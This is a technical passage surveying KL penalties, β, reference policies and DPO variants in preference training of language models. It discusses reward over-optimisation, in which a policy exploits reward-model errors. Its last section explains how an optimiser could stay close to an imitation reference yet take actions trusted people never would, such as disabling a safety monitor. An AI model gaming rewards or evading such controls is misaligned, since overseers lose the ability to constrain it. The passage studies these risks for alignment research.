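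Researchers disagree about whether a larger or smaller β means stronger preference training. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as greater pressure from the preferences, the opposite of what the target policy implies. Both readings are possible because β also affects the step size, as Kruzhilov showed. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss has size β/2, so if β is small enough, the updates are negligible and the model stays near the reference, even though the theoretical optimum is far away.

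Kruzhilov measured divergence from the reference at different values of β, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a fixed learning rate. The divergence hardly changed at very small β, peaked at 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. The loss doesn't reliably indicate the divergence either, since runs with almost identical loss curves can differ several-fold in KL divergence. A sweep that reports only β and a benchmark score therefore can't show how far the trained policy moved from the reference.

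### Accuracy and variety in reasoning tasks

Training on checkable answers uses much smaller values, or no penalty at all. For satellite imagery, *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) takes β = 0.001 from earlier work and compares it with the original GRPO default of 0.04. The smaller value did slightly better on three of four measures, and the larger one led to a period of long, often nonsensical responses. *iGRPO* (2026) reports its best overall score at β = 0.0001 but finds so little difference that it drops the penalty for simplicity.

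*AGPO* (2026) reports that, without a penalty, a Qwen model solved 77.2% of MATH benchmark problems on the first attempt and 96.6% with 256 attempts per problem. At β = 0.001, it solved 76.3% and 96.3%. The penalty brought no benefit on either measure, although performance declined noticeably in long runs without it.

Other tasks give the opposite result. *Where to Look* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to move to a target viewpoint. The fine-tuned starting model, which served as the reference, succeeded 24.8% of the time. Training reduced this to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01, so the stronger penalty preserved more of the reference's performance.

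Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer an explanation for such conflicting results. They trained a small transformer to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node graph. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but eventually produced only one path for each, and further training reduced its accuracy on new pairs. A stronger penalty preserved more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy. In their analysis, when the starting model gives a valid step a low probability, the penalty keeps that step from disappearing but also keeps it from becoming common. The penalty therefore helps when the starting model is already capable, but limits how much a weak one can improve.

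d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the trade-off on problems with several verifiably different solutions. Their diversity score is the probability that two correct answers from the model use different solutions. When they varied β for a small Qwen model, larger values preserved more diversity but reduced the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct.

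One alternative to a KL penalty is to store one example of each solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. Averaged over three types of problem, this method gave higher accuracy than a KL penalty at the same level of diversity. The penalty did better on Python programs and a task about choosing ingredients, where the reference policy already had a wide range of solutions. A developer who raises β to protect variety can keep only the variety that the reference policy has.

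### When more reward makes the model worse

A learned reward only approximates what people want. Past some point, a model can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, even as its answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Human judgments are too expensive to track this decline in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

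Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

- for reinforcement learning, d (a − b log d)
- for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, d (a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The first formula peaks at a divergence of exp(2(a/b − 1)), so the best distance from the reference depends on the quality of the reward model. Reward models did better when they were larger or had more training data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost no better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as the smaller model's.

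The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. This is evidence against the idea that the penalty leads to better policies, but Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their experiment also used a fixed gold standard, whereas people disagree with one another and are inconsistent in their own judgments.

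DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 prefers the answers of models trained with DPO and related methods. Smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

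*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their formulas to calculate the right KL divergence from the size of a preference dataset.

### A penalty or a budget

A developer can set a KL budget B instead of penalising divergence, and maximise the average reward among policies whose divergence is at most B. For a fixed reward, the two approaches can give the same policy. If the budget is binding, the best policy is the target policy for the β that makes the divergence equal B.

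A fixed β and a fixed KL budget have different effects when the reward changes. In the immigration example with rewards of 1, 2 and 2, the target policy at β = 1 diverges from the reference by 0.12 nats. Doubling every reward raises the divergence to 0.45 nats. Under a budget of 0.12 nats, the policy would stay the same, because only the relative sizes of the rewards matter.

A budget also limits the harm from a single large error. Suppose the reference gives a nonsensical response a probability of one in a million, and a faulty reward model scores it 20 units above everything else. At β = 1, the target policy produces it 99.8% of the time. A KL budget of one nat holds it to about 9.5%. The same limit would apply if the response were excellent and deserved its high score, so a budget mainly suits someone who trusts the reference more than large rewards.

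KL divergence is an imperfect quantity to limit. Reinforcement learning diverges far more from the reference policy than best-of-n sampling does for a similar result, so Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare methods. Some changes increase divergence without affecting reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a tight limit. An overall limit also permits extreme changes to the probabilities of individual tokens, as Liu and colleagues found with the end-of-response token.

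Even so, total divergence can matter when the reward is reliable. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which divergence from the initial model, measured on the new task, closely tracked how much the model forgot of earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). They measured divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, so limiting one does not necessarily limit the other. A developer worried about lost abilities still has reason to monitor total divergence, which a fixed β does not control.

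### The same β with different estimators

Developers estimate KL divergence from sampled responses, and several formulas are in use. With ρ standing for π_ref(y) / π(y), the common ones are

- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½ (log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Over the policy's own samples, k1 and k3 both average to the true divergence, and k3 usually varies less from sample to sample. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of the divergence can have a misleading gradient. The result also depends on whether the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward, as is usual in PPO, or adds it to the training loss, as in GRPO.

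*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares the methods by how strongly each raises or lowers the probability of a sampled response. In the table, a positive number means the probability goes down, and a negative number means it goes up. Every number is then multiplied by β.

| Probability relative to the reference | k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | k3 in loss | k1 in loss |
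|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 4.61 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-hundredth | −4.61 | −99 | 1 |

The first column of pushes gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. With k3 in the loss, the push on a response that has become too common never exceeds 1, but the push on one that has become too rare can be very large. With k1 in the loss, every response gets the same push. Because probabilities sum to one, these pushes cancel on average, so the penalty has no systematic effect at any β.

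The difference can be large even at the optimum. Treating each response as a single step, training with k3 in the loss comes to rest at

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (C − r(y))

where C makes the probabilities add up to one. In the immigration example, this gives the neutral response a probability of 0.45 at β = 1, close to the 0.46 under the standard objective. At β = 0.1, the standard objective leaves it 0.01%, while k3 in the loss leaves it 6.8%. The exchange rate of β ln k therefore does not hold for every system that reports a KL penalty.

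*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* supports the main points with GRPO runs on 7,300 mathematics prompts at β = 0.5. Adding k1 to the loss gave almost the same results as no penalty. Both k2 and k3 limited how far the model moved from the reference, but k2 kept it closer.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained larger Qwen and Llama models on mathematics. With k1 in the loss, Qwen became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and Llama at every value except 0.1. That fits the theory, because a gradient term that averages zero still adds noise, and a larger β adds more of it. Putting k3 in the reward made training collapse. Putting k1 in the reward, the only one of their four arrangements with a correct gradient, was stable and led to better results in mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. When samples come from an older version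 of the policy, none of the four has a correct gradient, though Shah and colleagues found that a penalty could still stabilise training.

### Trust in the reward and tolerance for error

Much of the disagreement over β makes more sense if β reflects both an estimate of how far the reward can be trusted and a tolerance for error. The tolerance concerns how readily one would depart from the reference even if the reward were exact.

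A simple model separates them. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the true advantage one should expect is then the measured advantage multiplied by

w = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

Let β₀ be the KL strength a developer would choose for an exact reward. Discounting the measured reward by w while keeping β₀ gives the same target policy as leaving the reward alone and setting

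β = β₀ / w

Suppose a developer decides that, if raters' preferences were known exactly, a 75% preference for a response should be enough to raise it from nine-to-one odds against to even odds. The exchange rate then gives a β₀ of 0.5. If noise accounts for half of the variance in the measured reward, w is 0.5 and β should be 1. The same change in odds now requires a measured preference of 90%, because the true preference is then only 75% on average.

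Evidence can improve the estimate of w. Developers can compare a reward model with fresh human judgments, and some already adjust β to the quality of the preference data. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, β-DPO, which also filters out outliers. A small w would explain why a large β helped with self-judged pairs. But over-optimisation shows that this model is too simple. If this kind of noise were the only problem, the true reward would never fall as the measured reward rose. It does fall, so the measured reward must become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference, and one value of w cannot describe the whole run.

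The choice of β₀ depends on whether one would rather lose a good behavior of the reference policy or keep a bad one, and measuring noise cannot determine that. In the experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues, changing β traded correctness against variety even though a program verified every answer.

Two developers could share a reward model and agree that w is 0.5. One is building a medical helpline on a carefully reviewed reference and requires a true preference of 90% to overturn the reference's nine-to-one odds, which makes β₀ equal to 1. The other is building a tool for writing fiction and accepts 55%, which makes β₀ about 0.1. They should set β to 2 and 0.2 respectively, even though they agree about how reliable the reward is.

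## What a reference policy makes likely, and what happens without one

A developer who relies on a carefully reviewed reference policy, like the one building the medical helpline, needs to know how that policy behaves. The KL penalty discourages training from removing behaviours that the reference makes likely, and behaviours that the reference makes very unlikely may never come up in training. Several methods use no reference policy, but they still favour some responses over others.

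### Where the content comes from

Pretraining gives a model its first probabilities. The model learns to predict a large body of text, so it tends to reproduce a view or style about as often as it appears in that text. Supervised fine-tuning then shifts these probabilities towards the answers in a much smaller dataset, which may come from hired writers, volunteers or other language models. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the choice between two such datasets was enough to change one Llama model's stance on immigration.

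Chen and colleagues describe two common sources of fine-tuning examples. Some developers combine datasets others have published, and some use the preferred responses from the same preference data they will train on later. With the second source, the raters' choices shape both the reference and the reward, so the same judgments are counted twice, as prior and as evidence. The effect on rankings seems small, however. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred responses, the models improved little at assigning the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, because the examples contained nothing about the rejected response. Many public models lack documentation of their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whose judgments they contain.

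Distillation can change the content again. A developer samples text from a large model, the teacher, and trains a smaller student to predict it. Developers often sample in a way that favours common text, which is roughly equivalent to raising every probability to a power above 1 and rescaling. In the immigration example, where the reference probabilities are 0.70 for neutral, 0.20 for supportive and 0.10 for opposed, a power of 1.25 changes them to 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. A power of 10 reduces the probability of the opposed response to less than four in a billion. A student could lose both minority stances this way without anyone deciding to remove them.

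### Coverage

Coverage is how well the reference policy's probability is spread over the behaviours one might want. Theorists usually measure it against a comparator, a policy that earns high reward. A common coefficient divides the comparator's probability for a response by the reference policy's, then averages this ratio over the comparator's responses. If the comparator always gives one answer and the reference policy gives it once in a thousand times, the coefficient is 1,000. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes that earlier work assumes a fixed upper limit on such a coefficient for every prompt.

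Poor coverage causes two problems of very different size. If a behaviour is rare under the reference policy, it needs more reward to offset the KL penalty, but the amount grows slowly. A behaviour k times rarer needs β ln k more reward, so a one-in-a-million behaviour needs only 6.9β more than a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, or 0.69 units at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gives a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, no amount of reward can offset the penalty.

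Sampling is usually the bigger obstacle. Among 100,000 responses, a one-in-a-thousand behaviour should appear about 100 times, but a one-in-a-million behaviour has a 90% chance of not appearing at all, in which case raters cannot reward it. The same limit applies to stored preference data if both responses in each pair come from the reference, as in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies the alternative, in which the policy being trained generates new pairs. Coverage can then improve during training because good responses become more common in the samples.

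### Align first or distil first?

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that researchers have concentrated on how to penalise departures from the reference and have mostly taken the reference as given. Developers who want a small model often distil a larger one first, then run preference training on the student, which also serves as the reference. This saves compute, but the student may have lost rare behaviours that its teacher had. In what Cha and Cho call a low-recall trap, the student seldom produces the lost behaviours, so training seldom rewards them, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving towards them. They recommend running preference training on the larger model and distilling afterwards.

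Cha and Cho first tested this on points in a plane. The true distribution had eight equal clusters, arranged in a three-by-three grid with the centre missing. They fitted a six-cluster model to it and distilled that into a model with four or three clusters. The reward rose to 10 at the centre of the target, which was one of the original eight clusters. In the case they illustrate, distillation barely changed how plausible the model's samples were under the true distribution (an average log density of −2.27 both times). But the model's average log density on true samples, their measure of recall, fell from −2.01 to −2.96. It is unclear how severe the distillation was in the main experiments, because they give the sharpening power as 10 for the illustration and 1.25 in the appendix.

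Before any preference training, the six-cluster model produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster student. Cha and Cho compared aligning before distilling with distilling before aligning over 20 random seeds, using PPO, GRPO and DPO. Aligning first led to higher reward and samples closer to the target in nearly every setting, usually with less variation between seeds. When distillation came first, reward levelled off early and longer training did not close the gap. With β at 1 or more, distilling first sometimes gave better recall, but only because the model had spread its probability widely without finding the target.

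Cha and Cho point out that the penalty becomes infinite as the reference probability approaches zero. In their grid, however, the nearest neighbouring cluster is 1.5 units from the target, and with the original variance its density at the target is e^22.5 times lower than at its own centre. The reward advantage of about 9.9 outweighs the resulting penalty when β is below 0.44. By this rough calculation, the theoretical optimum at smaller values of β would include the target even for a student that had lost it, so a failure to reach the target would come from sampling and optimisation rather than from the penalty.

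The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Cha and Cho treated the 1.7-billion-parameter version as the true distribution and trained a 360-million-parameter model on its samples. They then distilled the smaller model into a 135-million-parameter student, sampling at a temperature of 0.95, where values below 1 favour common text. Each training set had ten million sequences, all generated from the prompt "The". The target was another 135-million-parameter model, distilled at a temperature of 0.8, and the reward measured a text's probability under this target model. β was 0.7 for both PPO and DPO. To discourage repetition, Cha and Cho made the PPO reward decrease beyond a threshold of about 8.46. For both methods, they chose checkpoints from before the output lost its variety.

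Averaged over three seeds, aligning first gave better reward, closeness to the target and recall under PPO than distilling first. Even before its final distillation, the aligned 360-million-parameter model beat the distil-first model on reward and closeness to the target. Under DPO, aligning first was also better on those two measures, but distilling first had slightly better recall. Cha and Cho plot these results without stating the values.

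The evidence is weaker for language models than for clusters. The target was a concentrated version of the 360-million-parameter model's most common text, so neither order had to recover a rare behaviour. Aligning first also meant running preference training on a larger model, which changed the starting model as well as the reference. Cha and Cho acknowledge that the models were small, the prompt was simple and the reward was free of noise. A more direct test would keep the small student as the starting model and change only its reference.

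### When DPO stops learning from a pair

Cha and Cho also argue that DPO ignores pairs whose preferred response is rare under the reference. Let Δ be the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the policy in training, and Δ_ref the same difference under the reference. The strength of DPO's update on the pair is proportional to

β σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref))

If Δ_ref is very negative and Δ is about zero, the logistic term is close to zero, which Cha and Cho describe as gradient starvation. But training normally starts at the reference, where Δ equals Δ_ref and the logistic term is one half, however rare the preferred response is. The update weakens only as the policy improves on the reference, so it may be small by the time Δ is near zero and the ranking is about to flip.

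Chen and colleagues give the exact condition for flipping a pair that the reference ranks wrongly. If the reference favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69. At β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.13 if c is 20 and to 0.00005 if c is 100. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly had flipped by the point of lowest validation loss.

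*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. In its example, β is 1, the reference favours the rejected response by 3 nats, and training has reduced the gap to 1 nat. The ranking is still wrong, but the logistic term has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. A better reference helps only partly. Even a Llama 3 model already trained on preferences favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Length may account for some of these, since preferred responses are usually longer and longer texts have lower probabilities.

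Their remedy, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative, so the reference counts only for pairs where it favors the answer that raters preferred. In a controlled comparison, the policy ranked 60.4% of pairs correctly with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO, and HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO can amplify noise when the label is wrong and the reference is right.

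Whether the standard behaviour is a fault depends on what the reference is for. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO's decisions compare ratios of policy to reference probability, so a response can count as the winner even if the policy makes it the less likely of the two. Suppose the reference odds are 20 to 1 against a response that 80% of raters prefer. At β = 1, the optimal policy still has odds of 5 to 1 against it. For someone who treats the reference as a prior, this is correct, and HyPO has discarded information. But a developer who wants the majority's choice to be the more likely one has good reason to call the standard behaviour premature.

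### Stronger references

A developer who distrusts the usual reference could choose a better model. In the reference swaps by Liu and colleagues, the two stronger models scored 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2 on their own. The table compares the results for Tulu 2 and Mistral, each at its best β.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
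|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the model being trained (Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2). With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 performed worse after DPO than before it, and its output degenerated when β was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models need to be similar in architecture or pretraining data. They do not need the same tokeniser, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 have different ones. This evidence covers only four combinations, but a result from Yuan and colleagues fits the pattern. HyPO's average score fell by 4.1 points when they removed a stronger reference of the same architecture.

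The DPO update may explain this. When the reference is a different model, Δ and Δ_ref no longer start out equal, so some pairs may have almost no influence from the first step while others dominate. The starvation that Cha and Cho describe could then occur from the start.

### Leaving the reference out of the loss

Liu and colleagues prove that removing π_ref from the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising reward plus β times entropy. The target policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), as if the reference gave every response the same probability. In the immigration example, with β = 1 and rewards of 1 for the neutral response and 2 each for support and opposition, the neutral response gets a probability of 0.16 and the other two get 0.42 each, even though the reference made support twice as likely as opposition.

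This looks neutral only because there are just three responses. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens can produce about 10^47 sequences of just ten tokens, almost all of them gibberish. For one sensible answer to get half the probability, its reward would have to be about 108β higher than that of everything else.

In practice, the model still writes coherent text. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral this way, it scored 12.84, better than before training but worse than with DPO. Its average output length rose from 205 to 745, about twice the length under DPO. The uniform target cannot explain why the text stayed good enough to score well, so the model must have kept its fluency from the starting point. Liu and colleagues also tried a loss that in effect uses the probability of a response without its prompt as the reference, which favours text that is common whatever the question.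 The model trained with this loss scored 13.63.

Other methods replace the reference policy. SimPO scores a response by its average log probability per token and requires the preferred response to outscore the other by a set margin. This sets no prior on content, but it does set one on length, because a long answer and a short one score the same if their tokens are equally predictable. ORPO adds a term that raises the probability of the preferred responses, so whoever wrote those responses helps determine what the policy makes likely, as the reference otherwise would.

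Comparisons with DPO give mixed results. ORPO's reported score of 14.7 beat the Zephyr developers' DPO model, which used β = 0.1, but Liu and colleagues beat both by lowering DPO's β to 0.01. SimPO beat DPO in all four settings that Yuan and colleagues tested, even though they also tried DPO with β = 0.01. They also report length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training.

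| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

HyPO had a stronger reference and an extra margin here. Without them, it kept slightly more than half of its advantage over DPO in the Llama runs.

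*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes choosing between DPO and SimPO as a trade-off involving the risks of reference mismatch and reward drift. An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates reward drift. They multiplied the reference term in the DPO loss by values from 0 to 2. While the policy stayed close to the reference, it ranked more pairs correctly and won more comparisons against other answers. As it moved further away, its rankings kept improving but its answers got worse.

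### Matching the raters

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the reference policy as unfair. Even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, the KL penalty would multiply people's odds of preferring one response to another by the odds from an unaligned model. They want the probability of each response to be proportional to exp(r), so that a 70% to 30% split among people produces the same split in the output. They restrict this aim to questions without a single correct answer.

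They solve a differential equation to find a regulariser with this property. Apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, the only solution is −log π, which is an entropy bonus with a weight of one. This is the uniform reference again, with β fixed at 1, and here gibberish did become a serious problem. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The gap was much smaller for a larger Llama 2 model, which had a perplexity of 7.15, compared with 5.48 under the KL penalty.

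Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. The reference still determines which responses are acceptable, but no longer sets the odds between them. With a threshold of 0.3, the method reduced the mismatch between the Llama model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1. The average output also became more than twice as long.

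Even among acceptable responses, equal treatment depends on whether one counts wordings or stances. Suppose raters like supportive and opposed answers equally, but there are twice as many good ways to word the supportive one. A policy that gives every good wording the same probability will be supportive twice as often as it is opposed. To treat the two stances equally, one must first decide which wordings express the same stance.

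### Ruling outputs out

A developer may want some outputs never to appear, whatever their reward. In Bayesian terms, these outputs have a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can change. Xiao and colleagues initially included such a rule for meaningless text in their method, but relaxed it because the number of constraints made the problem too hard to optimise.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) explains a more basic difficulty, which is that the KL penalty cannot guide training if the reference gives any sequence zero probability. Language models normally give every sequence some probability, and the penalty is infinite for all such policies. The natural target is the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to outputs that pass a check. If three valid outputs have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two invalid ones have 0.25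 each, the filtered model gives the invalid ones zero and doubles the valid ones to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

A developer can approach this target by swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence, which keeps it finite. In practice, this means training the policy on samples that passed the filter. To enforce the ban exactly, the developer can check outputs after generation. Either way, the developer has decided that no preference, however strong, should bring back the excluded outputs, and feedback from raters will not correct a mistaken exclusion.

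### References that move

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that a fixed reference becomes too restrictive as training proceeds. PPO already limits how far each update can take the policy from its current version, so the policy has to stay close to two models that are moving apart. They replace the two limits with two KL penalties, giving the initial policy a weight of α and the current one a weight of 1 − α. They prove that this is the same as penalising divergence from a single reference proportional to

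π_initial^α × π_current^(1 − α)

A language model judged answers to 1,000 test prompts on a helpfulness task. Compared with the starting model's answers, it preferred standard PPO's 80.9% of the time and those of the new method, with its two penalties, 88.4% of the time. The new method also beat standard PPO in 58.5% of direct comparisons. He and colleagues attribute the improvement to better coverage, meaning that the moving reference gives more probability to high-reward responses.

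The formula also implies that if the rewards stay fixed and every round reaches its optimum, the log odds between two responses settle at their initial value plus the reward difference divided by αβ. Optimal training against the original reference with KL strength αβ gives the same log odds. In the immigration example, α = 0.5 and β = 1 lead to the same policy as keeping the original reference with β = 0.5, and support is still twice as likely as opposition. If α is zero, the reference resets completely each round and the effective KL strength keeps shrinking, as in the earlier example of training twice.

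Sampling errors in real training can change this ratio, and a moving reference does less to restore it than a fixed one. A developer might choose a moving reference to find good responses sooner, but it is not a way to correct the balance in the original reference.

### Checkable tasks without a penalty

When a program marks each answer right or wrong, all correct answers get the same reward, so without a KL term the objective doesn't favour using many solutions over repeating one. Dymetman notes that, at least in theory, adding a KL term with any small positive weight β favours the filtered reference, which is the reference policy restricted to correct answers.

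Real networks may be unable to represent that target, in which case a very small β can do harm. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five-output example above. One is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference's balance between the valid outputs. The other is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. These figures imply that the second policy scores higher on the penalised objective once β falls below about 0.064. This may be one reason a model can improve on its first attempt while finding fewer solutions over many attempts.

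Dymetman also suggests choosing a target accuracy μ instead of β. If the reference is right with probability a, the two are related by

β = 1 / (ln[μ / (1 − μ)] − ln[a / (1 − a)])

Reaching 99% accuracy requires a β of 0.17 when the starting accuracy is 20% and 0.087 when it is 0.1%, so the penalty would need only a modest reduction. Low starting accuracy is a much bigger problem for sampling. If GRPO draws 16 attempts at a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, all 16 will be wrong 98% of the time. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so when all 16 are wrong it learns nothing from that problem. Dropping the KL term doesn't change this, so training without a penalty still depends on what the starting model makes likely.

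### Does dropping the reference remove the choice?

He et al. describe regularising towards a reference as a "task-dependent design choice" that developers can sometimes omit. This is reasonable advice about the penalty, and developers of reasoning models and agents have followed it successfully. But training a model without a reference does not mean it has no prior.

A model trained without a reference policy can still depend heavily on its starting model. Yuan and colleagues applied SimPO to two versions of Llama 3, using UltraFeedback prompts and preferences for both. The version that began as a base model they had fine-tuned themselves scored 30.7, and the one that began as the official instruct model scored 46.0. For Mistral, the corresponding scores were 27.3 and 38.4. These benchmark scores do not show which of the starting models' habits or opinions survived training.

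The preference data favour some behaviours too. A reference-free loss compares only the responses in the dataset, and the models that wrote those responses determined which behaviours appear there. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, so responses that no rater has judged must become more likely. Which ones do depends on how the network generalises from its starting point, because nothing in the data determines it.

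Length normalisation, extra training on preferred answers, the learning rate and the stopping time also influence the result. Developers rarely choose these settings for their effect on a model's opinions. With an explicit reference and a known β, a developer can calculate the target policy's relative odds for any two responses and compare them with the trained model's odds. Without a reference, a developer whose raters had no preference between support and opposition could find out how the model balances the two only by training it and measuring the result.

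## Reference policies that imitate trusted people

A developer can justify a reference policy by saying that it imitates people the developer trusts. The KL penalty then keeps the trained model from doing things those people would not do. The developer only needs to trust them to avoid certain disastrous actions, such as disabling a safety monitor, even if their ordinary work is mediocre.

If the reference were an exact copy of the trusted people, it would be a strong defence, because no reward could offset the KL penalty for something they would never do. Limits on some other measures of difference from the reference protect much less. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that limit, only actions that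 maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference copies the trusted person perfectly.

In practice, developers have only an imperfect model trained to predict what people do. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy can stay close to such a model and still behave very differently from the people the model imitates.

### A coin that never lands heads

Training an imitator π_ref to predict a trusted person's actions pushes KL(person, π_ref) towards zero. This divergence is an average over what the person does, so it is large if the imitator gives very low probability to something the person often does, but barely changes if the imitator gives a small probability to something the person never does. Preference training then limits KL(π, π_ref). Keeping both divergences small does not guarantee a small KL(π, person), which the trained policy π needs to avoid what the person avoids.

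Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. KL divergence does not, as Cohen and colleagues show with a coin. Suppose the person's coin never lands heads, while the imitator and the trained policy both give heads a probability of 0.005.

| Divergence | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| KL(person, π_ref) | 0.005 |
| KL(π, π_ref) | 0 |
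| KL(π, person) | infinite |

The last value is infinite because a single head would prove that the person was not tossing the coin.

The imitator's estimate is reasonable. A statistician who began by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, and then saw 198 tails in a row, would put the chance of heads at exactly 1 in 200. But an optimiser can exploit the small probability left on heads. If heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0, the target policy at β = 0.1 chooses heads 99.1% of the time. Even a policy that always chooses heads has a KL divergence of only 5.3 nats from the imitator. With a thousand times as much evidence, the divergence would rise to just 12.2 nats.

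### Little constraint in new situations

In the coin example, more data at least increases the KL penalty for heads. The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues covers situations where this may not happen. Their imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the person's actions. It gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2^(−n), so simpler programs count for more, and it updates these weights as it observes the person. This idealised method, called Solomonoff induction, also predicts how the world will respond to actions.

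Let U be the utility function that the trained policy maximises, and let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time the next action would send an email to the White House. K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The theorem states that when E first occurs, for any value v below the best achievable, some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

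KL(π, π_ref) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(c)] × ln 2

Here d is a constant that covers the code for a search procedure and some bookkeeping, and c is v times the probability the imitator had assigned to the history so far. (The published statement divides by log 2, but the proof supports this tighter bound.) The bound means that once something new and easy to describe has happened, a nearly optimal policy can be close to the imitator, regardless of what the person would have done.

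The proof builds such a policy in four steps:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with expected utility above v and then follows it.
2. Take each program in the imitator's collection and make a modified copy, which behaves like the original until E happens and then switches to the search program. If the switch adds Δ bits, the copy has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight.
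3. Compare each copy with its original on the evidence. Before E happens, they make identical predictions, so no amount of training data can change their relative weights.
4. Add up the copies. Together they hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimising policy gives it. The log ratio is therefore at most Δ ln 2.

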